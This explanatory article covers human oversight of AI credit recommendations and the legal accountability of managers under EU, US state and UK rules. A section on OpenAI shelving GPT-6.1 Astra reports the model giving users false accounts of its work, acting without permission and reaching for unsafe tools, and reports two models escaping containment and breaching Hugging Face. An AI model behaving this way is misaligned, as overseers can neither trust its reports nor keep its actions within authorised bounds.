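# Human oversight of AI recommendations and the accountability of managers

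## What are human oversight and management accountability?

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system and stepping in when its outputs or behaviour create a risk. Management accountability means that the people who run an organisation must answer for the AI systems it builds or uses. Data protection law, newer laws on AI and the internal rules of many organisations require one or both, mostly for systems that affect someone's job, credit, health or liberty. The two duties usually fall on different people. A clerk, doctor or recruiter checks the system day to day, while a manager decides which system they use and under what conditions.

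### A refused loan

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. A lender buys a credit model from a software company. The model estimates each applicant's chance of default and recommends refusal when it exceeds 8 percent. It recommends refusing a self-employed electrician who wants €15,000 for a van. A loan officer reviews the score and the application papers, then either lets the refusal go out or approves the loan. The officer handles forty files a day at twelve minutes each, which fills an eight-hour day and leaves no time for phone calls. Overriding the model requires a written paragraph explaining why, while agreeing with it takes one click. The head of consumer lending chose the model, set the daily target and the time per file, and required the written explanation.

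The proposed refusal is an AI recommendation, an output that a person should consider before anyone acts on it. The decision is the step that changes the electrician's position. The legal scholar Bygrave (2000) wrote in *Minding the machine* that a decision has to bind its maker to some degree, and that calling a process "advice" does not by itself stop it from being a decision. So the lender cannot settle whether the refusal is a recommendation or a decision by printing "recommendation only" at the top of the screen.

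In this case, the officer is the reviewer, and disregarding, changing or reversing the recommendation is an override. The head of consumer lending is the responsible manager, the named person who answers for how the lender develops, deploys and supervises the system. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer; a lender that built the model for its own use would be both. The Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, one that can endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

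To "answer for" something here means to be accountable for it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take accountability to be "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. The officer owes an explanation for the electrician's file, and the manager owes one for the twelve minutes.

### In the loop, on the loop, and above it

At this lender, no refusal takes effect until the officer approves it, so the officer is a human in the loop. If refusals instead went out automatically each evening while an officer watched the day's list and could pull a file back, the officer would be on the loop, because outputs would take effect unless someone intervened. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, contrast both arrangements with processes "off the loop", in which nobody takes part or watches. Policy writing often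 blurs the difference between in the loop and on the loop. According to *Humans in the Loop*, Ben Green's survey of oversight policies mixes the two.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three separate histories of the phrase "human in the loop". In aviation, the human is there to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises the consequential act. In machine learning, the human supplies labels and corrections from which the system learns. A vendor who promises the lender a human in the loop may mean only the machine-learning sense, in which the officers' clicks go back into the training data.

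In either position, the officer judges one file at a time, so nobody can notice that the model has started to refuse electricians in general. Somebody has to look at a month of refusals together and have the power to change the cut-off or switch the model off. This is supervision of the system as a whole, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides into layers. The framework came out of a seminar of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists.

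Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, which the overseer halts, modifies or overrides before they do harm; their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight usually works on aggregates gathered over days or weeks, and leads people to recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, or to change the task and the organisation around it. A designer who watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy after a model goes into use, works at this layer. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, as when a hospital's compliance officer reads patient reports and orders retraining. At the lender the division might look like this:

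| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Loan officer | One application and its score | Override the recommendation |
| Systemic | Credit-risk analyst, with the provider's engineers | Refusals and defaults by month and type of applicant | Move the 8 percent cut-off, retrain the model, propose more minutes per file |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Complaints, override records, the contract with the provider | Order a correction or suspend the model |

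The last two are similar because both can end in retraining, but one is prompted by poor performance and the other by a legal or contractual duty.

The layers also depend on each other. An officer who sees three odd refusals of electricians in a week cannot repair the model but can report the pattern to someone who can, and Gaube and colleagues include such reports in their framework. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026), an opinion article, goes further and argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among professionals, between professionals and developers, and between professionals and the people their decisions affect. On this account, a confident-looking score may discourage an officer from asking a colleague. The article does not measure this effect, but having twelve minutes per file would also discourage the conversation.

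When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that responsibility could diffuse between two formally designated overseers. This is one practical reason to have a single named manager answer for all of the oversight, even when several people share the work.

### What the oversight is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in the loop. Several have little to do with accuracy. The person may be there to slow a fast process, preserve a job, or merely show that someone has acted. For the lender, four purposes matter most.

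One purpose of oversight is to catch errors. The model may have a fact wrong, or it may repeat a bias in its training data. It may also have the facts right and still misjudge the case, as when it treats an eight-week gap in the electrician's income as a sign of distress although the papers show a hospital stay followed by a full order book. In Michigan, for example, the unemployment agency let an automated system, MIDAS, accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages with no human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. Even 44 percent is a very high error rate for fraud findings, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what the reviewers added.

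Keeping someone answerable is a separate aim, and it can do harm when that person absorbs the blame for a failure and so shields the system and the people who designed or bought it. Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term they take from the researcher Madeleine Elish. They describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards, and the display showing which station controlled the steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

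A third purpose of human oversight is to give the affected person a hearing. People accept a decision more readily when they know the reasons and can give their side, and a model often cannot supply reasons that satisfy them. Some writers hold that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker claim more acceptable, that the human matters because of what they do, such as taking account of circumstances or letting the person contest the result. The lender must do more to meet this second standard, because an officer who never speaks to the electrician would meet only the first.

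Finally, someone has to be able to stop the system. If a faulty data feed records every applicant's income as zero, correcting files one by one will not fix the problem.

An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. The lender's present arrangement records an officer's name on every refusal, so it looks strong on answerability, but the officer had no say over the model. It may catch some errors, but it gives the electrician no hearing. It also cannot stop the model, because an officer who overrides all forty of the day's files has no effect on the forty at the next desk. Suppose the lender switches to automatic refusals, with an appeal to a senior officer who telephones the applicant. Applicants who appeal would get a proper hearing, but nobody would check the refusals of those who assume that the computer must be right. A monthly audit of 300 refusals could reveal a fault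 that affects electricians as a group, and the manager could then withdraw the model, but the audit would come too late for the electrician who needed a van on the third of the month.

The purpose of oversight also affects how much the overseer needs to know. *Don't blame me*, a 2026 study of people overseeing a drone, recommends that designers prioritize the overseer's understanding and influence when oversight is meant to prevent ethically bad outcomes. It treats both as less critical when the aim is mainly better performance.

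### When the power to override is real

An officer who has an "override" button may still be unable to use it. Crootof and colleagues think a person may fairly bear responsibility for a final decision if he or she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. Sterz and colleagues draw on philosophy for a similar list, in which an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. In daily work, these conditions mean that the officer needs authority, information, competence, time, and protection from punishment.

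Authority means that an override changes the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an action that the workplace ignores by default. The officer's override would be a pseudo-option if a credit committee routinely reinstated the model's refusals.

The officer needs information beyond the score, namely the applicant's papers, some account of what drove the estimate, and knowledge of where the model tends to fail. Competence is the ability to use this information, which here means knowing how a self-employed person's accounts normally look. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their formal definition because it largely overlaps with their other conditions, but they doubt that anyone could oversee a system well without it.

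The other conditions for human oversight depend on having enough time. An officer with only two minutes cannot read the accounts, however well trained they are. In extreme cases, a person has no power to intervene because the chance to do so passes before they can react.

Neither list names protection from punishment as a separate item, but it belongs there because reviewers who are penalized for overriding will do it less, even if the manual permits it. The penalty can be milder than dismissal. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining themselves, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The lender has both pressures, and its officers lose minutes from a fixed day each time they disagree with the model. The paragraph they write when they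 disagree has a legitimate use, since the manager needs some record of why officers depart from the model, but requiring a sentence for agreement as well would make the effort of the two choices more equal.

These conditions matter for blame as well as performance. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer who lacks them cannot oversee the system effectively or fairly be blamed when it fails. People in that position seem to sense this. In the drone study, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had a choice. At the lender, the head of consumer lending controls most of what the officer lacks, so the explanation for a bad refusal has to start with the head of consumer lending. It may also involve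 others, because several people can be responsible for the same risk.

### How the idea entered the law

The legal history begins with a French data protection law. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contained two rules for decisions that involve judging human behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person at all. Public bodies and private firms could use a profile, but not as the sole basis. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results. The text became law no. 78-17, which the *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980) of CNIL, the authority created by the law, dates to 6 January 1978.

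Few countries copied the French rule until the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 15 of the Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal traits, and it named creditworthiness as an example. In the European Commission's papers, Bygrave found two main worries behind this right. One was that people would lose the chance to take part in decisions about themselves. The other was that officials would defer to a computer's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", an early description of what psychologists call automation bias. This second worry concerns decisions in which a human takes part, yet the right covered only those that were "solely" automated. How much a human must do to take a decision out of that category has been in dispute ever since.

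The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 kept the right in Article 22, which covers automated individual decision-making, including profiling. All these provisions gave the electrician grounds to challenge a decision. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which shifted attention to the organisations that build and use the systems. The guidelines made human oversight a requirement of good design and distinguished between a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. A human in command controls the system's overall activity and decides whether to use it at all. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, obliged providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

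## What must managers do while an AI system is being developed?

Before the electrician applied for a van loan, staff at the software company had chosen the data used to train the loan officer's model, decided how often it could be wrong, and written the instructions that tell lenders where it tends to fail. The EU AI Act regulates these choices through duties on the provider, which is normally a company, and leaves the company a good deal of freedom over who inside it does the work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* page, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems under Annex I, which covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

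### Deciding which risks are acceptable

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system, with work repeated throughout the AI system's life. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, current to July 2026, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate those risks for normal use and for predictable misuse, such as a lender running a consumer-loan model on applications from small firms. It must then adopt measures against them, and review the analysis when data from real use reveal something new. The provider should remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

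The provider must test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. Suppose the software company's product manager sets two thresholds in March. The model may recommend refusing at most 6 percent of past borrowers who repaid, and this rate may be at most 2 percentage points higher for self-employed borrowers than for employees. In September the tests show a rate of 5 percent for employees and 11 percent for the self-employed, who make up a tenth of the sample. The overall rate of 5.6 percent is within the first threshold, but the gap of 6 points is three times the permitted maximum.

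The manager now has several options. The company could retrain the model on more people with irregular incomes, which would take months. It could sell the model for employees only, or tell lenders to assess self-employed applicants without it. Or the manager could raise the permitted gap to 6 points and release on schedule. That last option would defeat the purpose of setting thresholds in advance, and the dated record from March would show the change.

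Article 9 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It requires measures such that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges. The provider has to make this judgement, but the article does not require a board vote or a named executive.

The duty is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The software company cannot give the loan officer more than twelve minutes per file, but it must consider the knowledge and training it can expect of the lender's staff, and the setting in which they will probably use the model. If the company knows that lenders work at this pace, a forty-page explanation of each score is a poor safeguard. The controls officers use to reject a score are part of the same design work, although Article 14 governs them separately.

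### Responsibilities on paper and a signature

Article 17, on quality management, is the closest the Act comes to addressing managers directly. It requires the provider to keep written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping. The last subject, according to the European Commission's *Article 17* page, is an accountability framework "setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for all the others.

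A useful framework for the credit model would state who sets the thresholds, who may change them, who can stop a release, and who takes over when that person is away. Article 17 does not require this much detail. A company could probably comply by assigning tasks to job titles, and it could split the release decision among so many titles that nobody clearly made it. Smaller providers may use simpler arrangements if their systems still provide the level of protection the Act requires.

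If the lender had built the model itself, it would satisfy most of Article 17, including the accountability framework, by following the internal governance rules that EU financial services law sets for financial institutions. The AI Act's own requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting would still apply.

Put together, the provider's duties give its managers roughly the following work:

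| Stage | What managers have to settle | What the company should have on file |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, who is responsible for what | Risk analysis, accountability framework |
| Development | Which data to use, which risks to remove and which to control | Data procedures, design checks, technical documentation |
| Testing | Metrics and thresholds, before the tests start | The thresholds and the results |
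| Release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Signed declaration of conformity |
| After release | Whether new data change that judgement, whether to report an incident | Monitoring data, incident reports |

Only the release stage requires a person's signature. The provider must issue a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex V* page, the declaration must include the signatory's name and function, and on whose behalf they signed. It must also state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". An investigator can therefore find out who signed for the credit model, but signing does not transfer the company's duty to that person. Any personal liability would have to come from other law.

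The provider then keeps the declaration, the technical documentation and the quality management documents for ten years after it puts the system on the market. Article 18 does not list a separate record of internal disagreements before release. If an engineer objected to the 6-point gap and the product manager overruled them, the file might show this only if the company's own procedures required minutes of the discussion.

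### Separating the people who build from the people who check

The EU has more detailed expectations for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and could cause harm across society. The Act calls this "systemic risk" and presumes it when a model's training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. The legal duties the code covers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

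The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to few firms. Its chairs assumed when drafting it that 5 to 15 providers would be subject to its obligations, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The chapter is interesting for management accountability because it distributes responsibility among people with different reasons to care about a release.

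At an AI developer, for example, the head of research owns the risk, because the research creates it, and must manage it and respond to serious incidents. The chief risk officer supports and monitors that work, which includes conducting risk assessments, and must not also run research or product development. A committee of the board oversees the whole process. The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate, assures the board that it is adequate. The chapter calls these four responsibilities ownership, support and monitoring, oversight, and assurance.

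The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) refers to a "management body" with an executive and a supervisory function, because company law differs between countries. Its glossary allows one board to perform both functions or split them between separate parts of the board. Small and medium-sized firms may give oversight to a single board member. Everyone with an assigned responsibility should get suitable staff, money, information and computing power, and the management body has to oversee that allocation. This is sensible, since a risk officer who cannot get computing time to run a test depends on the people whose work the test would examine.

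Before release, the company defines measurable tiers of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and commits to go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. It also sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for these models. In the report, the company must justify why it found the risk acceptable, describe the conditions under which that would no longer be true, and explain how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. On request, a signatory must also be able to show its "key decisions" on assessing and reducing systemic risk.

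This goes much further than Article 17, but it doesn't establish who decides when the chief risk officer concludes that a model is too dangerous and the head of research disagrees. Under the chapter's recommendations, the risk officer is independent of product work but has no veto. The board committee oversees the process but doesn't have to vote on each release. A company could follow the recommended structure closely and still let the chief executive decide alone, as long as the Model Report described how that happened.

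### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have taken a lighter approach. Their laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models using the most computing power, and place the most extensive duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws address catastrophic risk, which California defines roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. None of these laws would cover a credit model.

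California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write and publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Two of the ten required topics concern management: how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and what internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, contains no template for a management structure like the one in the EU code, so a company whose risk officer reports to the head of research could publish that arrangement and comply.

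The law's force comes instead from requiring the developer to follow the framework it has written. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does so. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a company chooses to promise that its board will review every release, that promise therefore becomes a legal obligation, which gives a company worried about enforcement a reason to promise less.

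New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It requires large developers to publish details of their internal governance, including incident response, and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York's requirements may yet become more specific, because a new state office will have the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

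Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers must pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor examines whether the company follows the act's framework requirements and assesses its internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" (quoted from the statute in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outsider to consider whether particular senior people have both the task and the power to carry it out. The audit should therefore identify executives who lack the authority to delay a launch, whatever their title.

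According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, auditors must know frontier model safety, hold no financial interest in the developer, and accept no fee that depends on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor and decides which passages of the report to redact, for instance to protect trade secrets or security. It must publish the rest and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives a state body the right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The findings about senior personnel could therefore be the hardest part of the report for the public to see.

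The penalties are modest. All three states can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for later ones. New York originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so executives probably have more to fear from an embarrassing audit summary.

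### Standards and promises

The framework California requires must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which gives voluntary standards some indirect influence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under Govern, one of its four functions alongside Map, Measure and Manage, an organisation documents roles and lines of communication, and its executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, requires top management to set an AI policy and assign responsibilities, and an outside body can certify that a company complies. Both are voluntary, though a customer can make ISO/IEC 42001 certification a condition of a contract.

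Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is not the same as compliance with the AI Act. Europe has a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management that Article 17 of the Act requires. When that standard was still a draft, the law firm CMS explained that providers who meet its mandatory clauses would have a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites it.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on advanced AI. Its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so they apply at a higher level of the company than those of any of the state laws. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord.

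There is a reasonable case for this sort of self-policing, because the companies have the staff and access to test their models and can act within days, while the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. But a signatory that narrows its auditor's task or ignores its board committee faces no penalty under the accord, and a company that keeps its word may lose ground to one that does not. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point about competition, quoted in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting. The spokesperson accepted that safety starts with what the companies do, but wanted policies that apply across the industry rather than to a single firm.

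The regimes differ most in how far into the company they reach:

| Regime | Status and date | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 17 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | The company. It must allocate management's responsibilities, and a named person signs the declaration |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to meet duties in force since August 2025 | The company, which is expected to assign tasks to a board committee and particular executives |
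| California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | The company |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | The company, whose auditor examines the role of senior personnel |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, 2023 | Executive leadership or top management, if the organisation adopts them |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | The company, with a board committee |

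None of them makes a named individual legally answerable for the decision to release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The day before the White House signing, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without human help. The timing was commercially awkward because the public release was days or weeks away and OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to open the next day.

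Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal why the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also worse at staying within its authorisation. It went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off in which a model has to stay within bounds without becoming "lazy" when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

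This seems to be what a release review is for. Tests found a fault, someone compared the results with a standard, and the company gave up a launch. The fault is also directly relevant to human oversight, because a user who receives a false account of what an AI agent did has little chance of correcting it.

It is much less clear who made the decision. Reporter.gr attributes it to "the company". Jain explained the decision but may not have had the authority to make it. The press accounts mention no board vote, disagreement or executive who wanted to release the model anyway. They are also vague about the evidence. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal's report did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse.

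Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed the bar narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results. They also cannot check whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, would have passed the same test. OpenAI may also have shelved the new model partly to protect its reputation, as it was under scrutiny for its models' behaviour over the summer. The reports contain no evidence that Jain's explanation is false, but they also contain nothing that could confirm it.

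The laws would have required OpenAI to disclose more if it had released the model. California requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, and the EU code requires a Model Report before a model goes on the market. Neither requirement applies when a developer decides to hold a model back. The AI Office could still ask a signatory of the code for its records of key decisions, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could examine how the review worked. The public would see at most a redacted version of the auditor's report.

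Even a model that the public will never use needs documentation, because models can do damage before release. The Free Press Journal reports that two OpenAI models had escaped containment since July and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Staff may also keep using a model after their company shelves the public release, and the accounts don't make clear whether OpenAI's staff still do. California law addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. If OpenAI makes such an assessment of GPT-6.1 Astra, the state should receive at least a summary of it.

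## Who answers personally when an organisation uses AI?

Most duties during development fall on the company. British financial regulation also makes individual managers answer for the part of the business they run, and they can be fined or banned. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016, when confidence in financial supervision was still low after the banking crisis, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The regime has no special rules for AI, so managers answer for a credit model just as they do for a branch or a call centre.

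### How the British regime works

Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. It also submits a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what that person will be in charge of.

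If the firm later breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the duty of responsibility lets regulators act against that manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A code of conduct separately requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and meets the regulators' standards, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The regulator has to prove that the manager's steps were inadequate, and a bad result alone isn't enough.

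The regulators can fine a senior manager an unlimited amount, censure them publicly, suspend or restrict their approval, or ban them from the industry. A reckless decision that causes a bank to fail can also be a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Most cases are far less serious. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts. A supplier had built the system, and the PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier properly. This is probably the nearest precedent for a fault in a bought-in model. As of mid-2026 there had been no enforcement case about AI itself, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*.

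Both regulators told a parliamentary committee that they do not want a separate senior management function for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expect that in many firms attention will fall on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology, and on the chief risk function. But executives in charge of lending, insurance claims or complaints also answer for the AI tools that their areas use. There is a good argument for this arrangement, because a single AI chief would give the head of lending an excuse to stop asking about the model used to refuse customers. The drawback is that several managers may answer for one model while each assumes that another is watching it.

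### Three months of wrong refusals

Suppose the electrician's lender has a British business that receives 400 applications a day, 300 of them from people who would repay. The model normally recommends refusing 60 of the 100 who would default and, wrongly, 15 of the 300 who would repay (5 percent). Then more applicants start earning through apps that pay by the day, which was rare in the training data. The model drifts, and from March to May it wrongly recommends refusing 27 good applicants a day (9 percent). The loan officers accept every recommendation, so over sixty working days the lender turns away 720 more good customers than it normally would.

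An officer with forty files a day wouldn't notice the daily average of recommended refusals rising from 7.5 to 8.7. The lender can't check its mistakes directly either, since it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The best early sign is the rise in the overall refusal rate from 19 to 22 percent of applications. With 2,000 applications a week, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large.

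An investigator would first ask whether the firm had broken a rule, most likely the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The investigator would then read the Statements of Responsibilities to find out whose area the breach was in. The head of consumer lending chose the model, but might not hold a senior management function. In that case, the duty of responsibility would fall on the executive above them. The loan officers are not senior managers, so this duty doesn't apply to them, though the lender might still discipline them.

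Addleshaw Goddard think it unlikely that one senior manager could escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of technology and risk. At the lender, three executives might have to explain themselves:

| Senior manager for | What they may have failed to do | Records that would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer lending | Set a limit on wrong refusals, or react when refusals rose | Approval paper with test results and known weaknesses, weekly refusal and override figures, dated questions and replies |
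| Operations and technology | Find out from the software company that the model was losing accuracy | Contract terms on notice of faults and updates, a log of model versions, tests after each update |
| Risk | Make sure that someone independent was checking the model | Alert thresholds, audit samples, messages that passed a warning upward |

On the same facts about the model, the executive for consumer lending could be judged well or badly, depending on the executive's response. Suppose a report in the third week shows refusals at 22 percent. The executive asks why, and an analyst replies that applicants have become riskier. Unconvinced, the executive has two senior officers reread 200 refused files without seeing the scores. They would have lent to 62 of those applicants, compared with 40 in a similar check before launch. After five weeks the executive suspends the model and offers the refused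 applicants a new assessment. By then the lender has refused 300 additional good customers, but the executive has a strong case for having taken reasonable steps.

Monitoring protects a manager only if they respond to it. If the executive receives the same report but never answers it, the drift continues for the full three months, and the report becomes some of the regulator's best evidence against them.

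An officer's approval of every refusal would be a weak defence. In October 2026 guidance, the FCA warned firms against relying too heavily on a human to prevent poor outcomes, and suggested they consider changing the model or how they use it. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes this warning in connection with AI agents, but the reasoning applies equally to officers with twelve minutes per file.

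### Can managers answer for models they do not understand?

Firms have objected that holding senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to have that understanding. David Geale, one of its executive directors, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI. The committee also heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools and, apparently, that fear of personal liability was discouraging some firms from using AI.

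I find the objection about opacity weaker than it first appears.

A head of lending could never explain every judgement made by a hundred loan officers, but still answered for them by setting limits, sampling files and looking at results. The same methods work for an AI model whose inner workings nobody can follow.

Changes by suppliers are a harder problem, because one software update can alter every recommendation overnight, which is unlikely to happen with a hundred human officers. After contact with about 140 firms during 2025, the FCA acknowledged that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit their own risk frameworks (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026)). Sheldon Mills, another FCA executive director, asked what "reasonable steps" would mean for a model with components from outside the firm,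 according to the blog Burning Cost (2026).

The FCA suggests that firms consider negotiating a right to advance notice of updates. With notice, the lender could run old applications through the new version and compare the results before switching. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get such a clause. Its manager could still test the model regularly and keep a way of working without it, but this costs money, and at some point the reasonable step is not to buy the model.

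Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot and puts imperfect safeguards in place, after advisers warn that the tool may sometimes behave unexpectedly for reasons nobody can yet fix. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. The outcome is the same as before for 95 percent of customers, but the other 5 percent suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but considers the point arguable under the present regime.

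Much would depend on what happened after approval. The warning gave the manager a reason to look for failures from the first day, so keeping the tool running after they appeared would be much harder to defend than launching it. The average gain in speed wouldn't settle the matter, because the customers who benefited are not the ones harmed.

### The guidance of October 2026

In a report on AI published on 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to issue comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. According to the law firm Linklaters, the committee also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies under the regime for critical third parties. That would give regulators some direct oversight of suppliers that an individual bank manager cannot easily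 influence.

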